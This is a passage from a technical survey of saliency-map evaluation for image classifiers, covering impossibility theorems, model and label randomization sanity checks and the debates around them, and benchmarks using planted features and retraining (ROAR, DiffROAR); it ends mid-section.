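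The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features. The user wants to know how the model behaves near the picture, for instance whether slightly brightening a certain pixel would raise the score.

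Suppose two models each have one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A is the straight line $f(x)=x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Integrated gradients gives the input a credit of $f(1)-f(0)=1$ in both models. Yet increasing the input slightly from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, and a user who sees only the credit can't know which model it came from.

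Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always build such a pair. For any local behaviour and any credit value there is a model that has both. Let specificity be the chance that the user correctly recognises a rising model, and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model. Any way of reading the map then satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

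A coin flip scores 0.5 on both measures, so no way of reading the map is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood, which a black image usually is. It also requires a family of models that can represent functions made of a few linear pieces, which ReLU networks of moderate size can.

The plain gradient succeeds where these methods fail when the question is about small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can then distinguish, without error, models that respond to a pixel from models that barely do. This guarantee doesn't hold for larger changes. The gradient uses no baseline, so the model's behaviour far from the input doesn't affect it.

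The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues describes the worst case over all the models in the family. A user who knows that a network came from ordinary training on photographs might do better than chance, and they say their theory doesn't rule this out. They also proved an average-case result for a very simple family of curves, in which the sign of the credit is wrong for at least a quarter of the models. In experiments with trained convolutional networks, they used integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME to predict whether the output rises with a pixel's value and whether it responds to the pixel at all. The results were close to guessing for all five methods. Those tests sampled ten individual pixels per picture, which is a harsher standard than whether a map marks the right region. The theorem concerns how a model reacts to changes, so it doesn't show that maps for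 two classes must look alike. They recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times on altered inputs.

### When a local explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a user learns about a model from an explanation of a single case. They begin with all the functions the model could be, given what the user already knows, and keep those that make the same prediction for the case. The explanation then narrows the set further. They call it informative if the remaining set is less complex, not just smaller. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit labels assigned by coin flips (Rademacher complexity).

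By this standard, the user learns nothing substantial from a gradient if the model could be any differentiable function. Suppose a function of one input has value 1 and slope 1 at some point. Its value one unit away could be anything, because a smooth curve can bend arbitrarily sharply. The slope becomes useful if the user also knows, from a source other than the explanation, that the second derivative never exceeds 0.5 in size. The value one unit away must then lie between 1.75 and 2.25.

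Günther and colleagues prove that gradient explanations become informative for functions with small slopes and little curvature, or when the provider guarantees that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case. They also prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

A gradient that is uninformative in this sense can still be exact at the point where it was computed. Whether it counts as uninformative also depends on the starting set of functions. Trained image classifiers are a much narrower set than all differentiable functions, and nobody has shown which bounds on slope and curvature hold for them around ordinary photographs. Günther and colleagues developed their framework for tabular data, such as loan applications, and leave image classification to future work.

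## Experiments that randomize the model or its training labels

Most proofs about saliency maps concern small or random networks, so they don't show how much a trained network's map depends on what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two ways to test this. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a second network on shuffled labels. Each test compares the normally trained network's map of a picture with the other network's map of the same picture. If the maps match, the method that made them can't explain what the network learned from its data.

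Some popular methods did badly on these tests. Guided backpropagation maps, for example, barely changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, while gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Later papers accept the idea behind the tests but dispute how to run them and what the results prove.

### Overwriting the weights

The largest experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet whose five best guesses include the right label for 93.9 per cent of test pictures. Adebayo and colleagues first randomized the weights in the top layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. They then randomized the block of layers below it as well, and continued down towards the pixels in 17 steps, computing new saliency maps for the same picture at each step. They call this cascading randomization. After the last step, the network keeps only its architecture, meaning the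 number, type and arrangement of its layers.

In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers a map depends on. They also ran both versions on smaller networks. Two read handwritten digits from MNIST, a convolutional network with 99.2 per cent test accuracy and a fully connected network with 98.7 per cent. Two more classified the small pictures of clothing in Fashion MNIST. They drew the random weights from a bell-shaped distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

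### Measuring whether two maps match

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by value and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. One version keeps the signs of the values and the other uses absolute values, so the two can give opposite results for the same maps. For example, the four-pixel maps (3, −2, 1, −4) and (−3, 2, −1, 4) have a correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without them.

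The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch for average value, contrast and pattern. Another measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a map. Here "gradient" means the change in brightness across the map, not the slope of a class score.

Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with saliency maps for 50 ImageNet pictures to find out how unrelated maps would score. All four average scores were within 0.005 of zero, so a score well above zero means that two maps are alike. But the researchers did not set a score at which a method fails, and much of the later dispute comes from this omission.

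### Results with random weights

The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not change at any stage of the cascade, in any of the networks. Overwriting single layers also made almost no difference. Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The trained network and a completely random one produced virtually indistinguishable maps. This fits Nie and colleagues' theory that guided backpropagation largely recovers the input image.

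The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. The Grad-CAM result is less clear than a pass suggests, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed high, close to those of the two guided methods.

Smooth maps can be similar by one measure and unrelated by another. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer, a different type of network, on medical images. After full randomization, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original map, where 1 means the maps are proportional. But the most highlighted tenths of the two maps had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

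For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map's values. In maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG also showed a resemblance to the original map, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradients by the image, so the bird appears in the map whatever the gradients are. A viewer would therefore see the same bird, although the positive and negative values within it had been reshuffled.

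SmoothGrad's map of the bird changed a good deal but did not become pure noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that it came to look something like the output of a noisy edge detector.

### Results with shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7. They trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training pictures. Because the labels no longer have anything to do with the shapes, the network has to memorize them, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures.

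Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially between the normal network and the one that had memorized randomized labels. Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs changed but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network was trained on meaningless labels.

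Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly in the label test, though they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so this test is weaker evidence against the method than the weight test is. The label test also covered only MNIST and Fashion MNIST, whose images show a single object on an empty background, which almost any map will outline.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three ImageNet pictures, using SSIM to measure similarity. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. When they erased everything in a picture except its edges and recomputed the maps, those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM looked much the same.

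A saliency map that looks like an edge detector's output can still depend on the model, since a trained network may rely on edges. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose maps have this look, and compares its maps for 100 pictures before and after randomizing all the weights of an ImageNet network. The average correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.278, and the highlighted regions overlapped in only 4.2 per cent of their combined area. A viewer therefore can't tell from the outlines alone whether a method ignores the model.

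### Signs and blank pixels

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that integrated gradients maps from trained and randomized networks had nearly perfect rank correlations on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, replied in a note that the high correlations came from how the paper computed them.

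Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives them all the value zero, whatever the network. Suppose eight of a picture's ten pixels are black, and the method gives the other two the values 1 and 2 for one network and 2 and 1 for another. The two maps rank those two pixels in opposite order, but their rank correlation over all ten pixels is 0.975 because the eight shared zeros dominate it.

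Sundararajan and Taly repeated the calculation on 50 digits, using only the pixels that were not black. Ignoring signs, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random and levelled off at about 0.4. It can't fall much further, because both maps are still multiplied by the same picture. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424. With signs included, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

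They recommend showing positive and negative values separately. Displayed this way, the trained network's maps marked whole pen strokes, while the randomized networks' maps broke the strokes into pieces. The sum of the values, which equals the change in the class score, also approached zero as the weights became random. The usual display hides this drop because it rescales every map to full brightness.

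The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without signs, and its ImageNet results agree with Sundararajan and Taly's reply. Both sides accept that the numbers change while the visible shape persists, but they disagree about which matters. Sundararajan and Taly say they haven't shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy, and they call for more work on how viewers read the maps. The original criticism still holds for a user who sees only an unsigned heat map.

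Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, isolated the effect of the picture by leaving out the factor $x_i-x_i'$ from integrated gradients. On an Inception network, the maps without this factor looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM scores were about half those of the full method. Removing the factor also means that the attributions no longer satisfy completeness.

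They then repeated the weight test on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. This time, even the full version of integrated gradients gave very different results when the weights were randomized. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the credit over that list cancels most of the input's own pattern. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) similarly reports that integrated gradients does fairly well in randomization tests on a weather-forecasting model. The method therefore does poorly on photographs in large part because it multiplies by a picture that people can recognise.

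### Pictures with only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the maps for a trained and a random network can match because the picture contains little else to highlight. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. Matching maps would then not be evidence of a flaw in the saliency method. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where most pictures show one centred object.

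They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(t\mid x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, $S(x;M')$ is the map from an untrained network, and $\Pr(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the picture $x$ belongs to task $t$. The original test is the special case where every task is natural, such as naming the digit.

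Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should respond to different parts of an image. In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image of a digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. On the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps differed from the untrained network's map.

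In another task, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a fixed group of five classes. The network was about 77 per cent accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for a random network.

These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Its failure on ordinary photographs still counts against it, because the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed on those same photographs. Yona and Greenfeld judged their results from example maps and gave no similarity scores. Their criterion is also lenient, since a method can pass if its maps change on a single specially built task. They acknowledge that this criterion may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

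The result of the weight test also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three networks that draw boxes around the objects in a scene. They used guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each, and rated the maps for 15 pictures on a visual checklist with a top score of 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, whose randomized maps resembled edge detection. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 but guided backpropagation scored only 1.

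Guided backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLUs. The method's special rule for ReLUs therefore never applies, and it reduces to the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised their SSIM scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude in their text that all the methods pass, but their figure captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing. The study used 15 pictures and a subjective checklist, so it mainly shows that a result from one network may not carry over to another.

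### Noise, and the layers that stay intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two kinds of test that give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do worse than gradient methods in tests that randomize the network's weights, but they did better when the researchers used the maps to choose which parts of a picture to hide. The researchers tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, blurring the 30 regions with the highest map values one after another and recording how quickly the probability of the class fell. Several of them had helped to develop LRP.

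They trace part of the contradiction to noise. SSIM takes the patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps and multiplies a factor that compares their average values by a factor that compares their patterns. The second factor is

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B)+k}{\text{var}(A)+\text{var}(B)+k}$$

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two patches vary together, var is the variance within a patch, and $k$ is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is close to zero and so is the index. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots for each map would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which improves their scores in the same way. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate sensitivity to the weights from noise.

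Their other objection is to randomizing the top layers first. While only those layers are random, the lower ones still detect the same features, and whatever they filter out can't affect the output, so any faithful map should stay partly the same. In an experiment with VGG-16, they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomized the rest. The LRP maps for a photograph of a fish still marked its outline, and the maps for the other pictures still showed plain areas, such as grass and the surface of a lake, as unimportant.

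Strong signals also tend to remain strong. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the second group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3 per cent. Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after randomizing a single layer were clearly correlated. If randomizing a layer doesn't change the output much, a faithful map shouldn't change much either.

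These arguments justify some similarity while the layers are being randomized in turn, but they don't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when every layer was random and no learned features were left. The hiding test is also an uncertain way to judge maps, as Binder and colleagues partly concede. Blurring removes the edges from a detailed patch but changes almost nothing in a patch of plain sky, so a map that marked edges without regard to the network could do well on the test.

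The top layers separate one class from another. In a typical network, the score of a class is a weighted sum of features, and each class has its own set of weights in the last layer. Replacing only those weights with random values is therefore like asking for a map for a made-up class. If a method's map barely changes after this replacement, its maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" will probably look alike too.

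*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps from before and after, using SplitLRP, a method related to LRP. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99. The intact lower layers can explain why the maps share blank areas, but they hardly explain why the ranking of the pixels stays the same when the layers that choose the class are random.

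Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects a map, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two changes to the weight test. One reduces noise before comparing the maps, by adding small disturbances to the picture 50 times and averaging the resulting maps for each network. The scores of gradient methods became markedly worse, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore improved the gradient methods' scores, but most of the gap between methods remained after it was reduced.

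The other version drops the comparison of two maps. It assumes that a faithful map should become more disordered when the whole network is random. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's values into bins, let $p_i$ be the share of pixels in bin $i$, and compute the entropy $\xi$ before and after:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ the map from the random network, and $q$ the score. If 80 per cent of the pixels fall into one bin and 20 per cent into another, the entropy is 0.50. If randomization spreads them evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the score is 0.39.

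Under this measure, the rankings changed considerably, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best across all the networks and datasets. As a check, Hedström and colleagues included a method that assigns random values. It usually scored lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings it slightly outscored Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

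The entropy depends only on how many pixels have each value, not on where those pixels are. If a map's highlighting moved from the bird to the sky but the mix of values stayed the same, the map would score zero, the same as an unchanged map. Guided backpropagation's better rank therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that its maps keep their shape.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests themselves, on a scale where 1 means a test is unaffected by minor disturbances and responds to serious ones. The average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. The new versions generally scored higher than the original, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

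They note that every method they examined changed at least slightly under randomization, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test, including guided backpropagation, which failed most clearly in 2018. Without an agreed threshold, the same small change can count as a failure in one paper and a pass in another.

### Randomized networks and wrong answers

If a saliency map stays the same when all the model's weights are randomized, the method fails the test and can't help a developer find a fault in those weights. It might still describe the picture or the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues allow for such uses, and they describe their work as a step towards stricter evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

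Passing a randomization test proves much less than failing one, though some researchers treat it as an endorsement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that maps from a new type of classifier changed a lot after randomization and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

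It is easy to construct a method that passes and yet ignores the class. Take the gradient of the sum of all the class scores:

$$M(x)=\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_k S_k(x)$$

Randomizing the weights changes this map, just as it changes the ordinary gradient. But the map is the same for "dog" and "cat", because the sum doesn't depend on which class the user selects.

Passing these tests does not mean that a method's maps will reveal a mistake. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, whereas a network that misclassifies a Labrador as a beagle still has its detectors for ears, fur and snouts, and usually uses them well. Grad-CAM passed both tests according to Adebayo and colleagues, but its map showed no sign of the error in Marques's example of the Labrador.

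The network trained on shuffled labels is somewhat closer to an ordinary classifier making a mistake, since it gives wrong answers to most new pictures. But it is wrong because its training labels didn't match the pictures, while an ordinary classifier learns from mostly correct labels and still gets some pictures wrong. Neither this test nor the one that randomizes the model compares a trained network's saliency maps for pictures it gets right with its maps for pictures it gets wrong.

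## Tests against planted features and expert annotations

Checking whether a saliency map marks the right pixels requires knowing which pixels the classifier used. Nobody knows this for an ordinary network trained on photographs, so researchers build artificial cases where they know at least part of the answer. They paste objects into scenes, plant marks that give away the label, or delete the highlighted pixels and train a new network. Others have compared maps with radiologists' judgements, which show where an expert would look, not which pixels the network used.

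No method passes all of these tests. Grad-CAM did better than most methods in two benchmarks, but neither it nor four others reliably found features that researchers had planted with particular care. The best evidence for saliency maps comes from averaging them over many pictures, which revealed a watermark before accuracy changed much.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photograph collection and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

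A dog in a bedroom should matter much more to the object network than to the scene network. Yang and Kim confirmed this by taking the objects out again. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, which is about what guessing achieves with ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. A good saliency method should therefore give the object's pixels more credit when it explains the object network. Yang and Kim's model contrast score measures the difference:

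$$\text{MCS}=G(f_{\text{object}})-G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

$G$ is the average map value inside the object's outline, with each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM had the highest score among the saliency methods.

A finer version of the test used ten scene networks that differed in how many scene classes contained a dog. A dog is a strong clue to the bamboo forest label if it appears only in those scenes, and becomes useless if it appears in every scene. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent in the network with the fewest dog classes, and only from 95 to 93 per cent in the one with the most. The importance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog followed this decline closely. The other saliency methods changed much less, and guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges whatever the network had learned.

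Yang and Kim also ran two tests on single networks. In the first, the scene network does slightly better without the pasted object, so the object should get less credit than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often, while randomly chosen regions meet it about half the time. In the second, they adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left all the class scores nearly unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient still gave the dog's region much more credit than the scenery in over 80 per cent of the pictures. Integrated gradients highlighted the dog clearly, probably because it multiplies its gradients by the pixel values. A user seeing this map would conclude that the dog had influenced the answer, when it had almost no effect.

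The gradient did well on the single-network tests but had a low model contrast score, so a method's rank depends on what the user wants to know. All three tests detect only importance wrongly assigned to unimportant features, so they wouldn't catch a method that fails to highlight important ones.

### Planted features that a network has to use

A network may not use a planted clue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a scene network could recognise the bamboo and ignore the dog. The drop from 97 to 78 per cent is good evidence that Yang and Kim's network did use the dog in some pictures, but it doesn't show how much the dog affected the classification of any one picture.

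The problem is more serious in a 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. They put dogs and birds on different backgrounds, found that a network could classify the pictures from the background alone, and concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate when given only the animal, so either region could have been the right one to highlight.

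In their own design, they took photographs of two bird species and relabelled each one by coin flip, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the pictures with the positive label, by adding a watermark or changing the blur, brightness, hue or noise in part of the picture. A network that does much better than 50 per cent on new pictures must be using the alteration. On a test set of 200 pictures, the chance of getting 95 per cent right by luck is less than one in $10^{40}$.

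The score is the share of the map's total absolute value that falls on the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map value at pixel $i$. The region counts in unaltered pictures too, because a network may output "negative" when it detects no watermark there. A correct map should score close to 1. A map with random values would score about the region's share of the picture's area.

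Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70 of which were more than 95 per cent accurate. On these 70, they measured how much of the credit the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP gave to the region that carried information about the label. No method consistently gave it close to all the credit. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture. That is clearly better than a random map, but nearly a third of the credit still went to pixels that carried no such information.

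The maps often highlighted an existing watermark more strongly than the place where one was missing. This makes sense for a method such as LIME, which can cover an existing watermark but can't create one. A map may therefore mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer.

As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must rely more on the alteration, so saliency maps should attribute more of the prediction to it. Only SHAP did this consistently, and only for watermarks. SHAP was also better at finding larger watermarks, although developers most need help finding artefacts that are hard to see.

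Some of the shortfall may come from the networks rather than the saliency methods. A network trained on random labels can still respond to the bird. High accuracy limits how often the bird changes the network's answer, but not how much it changes the class score. Zhou and colleagues consider such distractions small and argue that users mainly need to know where the accuracy comes from. They advise developers to test their saliency method first by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

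### A digit beside an uninformative block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested networks that were right almost every time but whose gradient maps highlighted something irrelevant. Each picture consisted of two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a square pattern of lines that was the same in every picture. The digit was at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

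Shah and colleagues' networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed an answer, but the gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When they put the digit at the top of every picture and trained again, the gradient highlighted only the digit. They call the problem feature leakage, because the map for one picture highlights places that matter in other pictures.

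A model with two pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose that one pixel, $t$ or $b$, is 1 or −1 and the other is 0, and that the label is the sign of the pixel that isn't 0. The model

$$S=t+b$$

is always right. For the picture (1, 0), its gradient is (1, 1), and it would be (1, 1) for (0, 1) as well. The gradient correctly shows that the score would respond to a change in either pixel, but not which pixel determined the label of this picture. Gradient times input would give (1, 0), the right answer, but only because the uninformative pixel is zero. The pattern in Shah and colleagues' pictures isn't blank, so multiplying by the picture wouldn't remove it.

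A linear model like this one has the same gradient for every picture. A deeper network could adapt its gradient to each picture, but Shah and colleagues proved that it does not always do so. They studied pictures made of many blocks, with the signal somewhere in the first half and never in the second. They showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the largest possible margin of safety while its gradients are equally large on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second. If training converges, it produces a classifier with this margin. In a test with ten positions, a network with 10,000 hidden units had this pattern of gradients and still classified every picture correctly.

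Adversarial training largely removed the leakage. It alters each picture slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and trains the network to classify the altered picture correctly. The gradient maps of the resulting networks marked the digit and left out the pattern. However, adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures from ordinary photograph collections.

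### Grids in which some cells can't affect the score

The Grid Pointing Game also tests maps against a known answer. Researchers arrange pictures of different classes in a grid and check whether the map for each class falls on that class's cell. Only the target class changes, as in Rudin's husky and flute example. In a two-by-two grid, a map whose values were spread evenly regardless of the class would have 25 per cent of their total in the right cell.

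However, credit outside the right cell isn't always a mistake, because the network processes the whole grid together and a dog in one cell may lower the score for "cat". *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes a stricter version of the test, DiFull, which passes each cell through the network's convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own final classifier. The other cells then can't affect the score, so any credit they receive must be wrong. A less strict version, DiPart, keeps the network closer to normal and only partly controls what can influence the score.

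The same paper also compares methods at the same network layer. Grad-CAM's usual maps come from a later layer than those of most gradient methods, so comparing them directly confuses the effect of the method with the effect of the layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same grid settings.

*AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings, which remove doubt about the right answer. According to the paper, though, these settings may seem primitive compared with real data and the networks trained on it. Like the randomization tests, such a test works best as a minimum requirement.

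### Deleting the highlighted pixels and training again

If a map identifies the important pixels, deleting them should make the picture hard to classify. But as with occlusion, the network may fail only because the altered picture is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information remained in them.

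Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks after each deletion. They ranked the pixels of every training and test picture with a saliency method, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the result. A better method should make accuracy fall further. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after they deleted the top 90 per cent of pixels.

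| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| VarGrad (from gradients) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

At this level, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were less useful than either a random order or the edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse still on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. A new network trained without the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest still reached 65.02 per cent accuracy, less than two points below the accuracy on intact pictures. VarGrad, which also adds noise repeatedly but measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies, did far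 better than any of them. So did a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging them.

The poor results depend partly on the signs of the map values. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so pixels with strongly negative values counted as the least important. When they squared the values first, which gives the same order as ranking by absolute value, the three basic methods did slightly better than a random order. The signed ranking therefore explains why these methods had done worse than random, but squaring alone doesn't explain why VarGrad did so well.

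One possible reason is the shape of the deleted area. VarGrad tended to delete whole objects, while the basic methods spread their deletions over the picture. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a new network can often guess what scattered holes contained, but it can't recover a deleted object. A method could then score well because its map is smooth. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in the benchmark linked to the blurriness of the maps. This bias also makes it harder to interpret a result in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), where Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, was among the best methods on the small pictures of CIFAR-10.

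Retraining causes another problem, because the new network isn't the one the maps explain. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that uses only one of two equally informative features. If researchers delete that feature because a correct map highlights it, the retrained network can learn the other one and be just as accurate, so the benchmark would count the map as wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, so they test several levels of deletion.

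Shah and colleagues changed the comparison. They trained one network on only the pixels with the largest absolute gradients and another on only those with the smallest:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

A positive value means that the gradient ranks the more informative pixels higher, and a random ranking would average zero. For residual networks, a common type of deep convolutional network, the value was negative on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below about 40 per cent. Pixels with small gradients were therefore more useful for classification than those with large gradients. With $k$ at 20 per cent, three other types of network scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, and adversarially trained versions scored about 15.

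Because the ranking ignored signs, this is stronger evidence against the gradient than ROAR's comparison with a random order. It still depends on the assumption that a retrained network learns the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and built their two-block pictures partly to check the conclusion in a case where they knew the answer.

### Testing the difference between two classes

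Most deletion tests measure how one class's score changes, so a map could pass by marking features that many classes share. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users often want to know why the network chose one class over another, and that the usual tests don't measure whether a map explains this. They propose four new measures and apply their framework to ten saliency methods, four types of network and three datasets.

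One of these measures, the contrastive contrastivity score, takes a map that is supposed to explain why the network prefers class $B$ to class $A$. It blacks out the top 10 per cent of the map's pixels, then the top 20, and so on up to 90, and follows the gap between the two probabilities:

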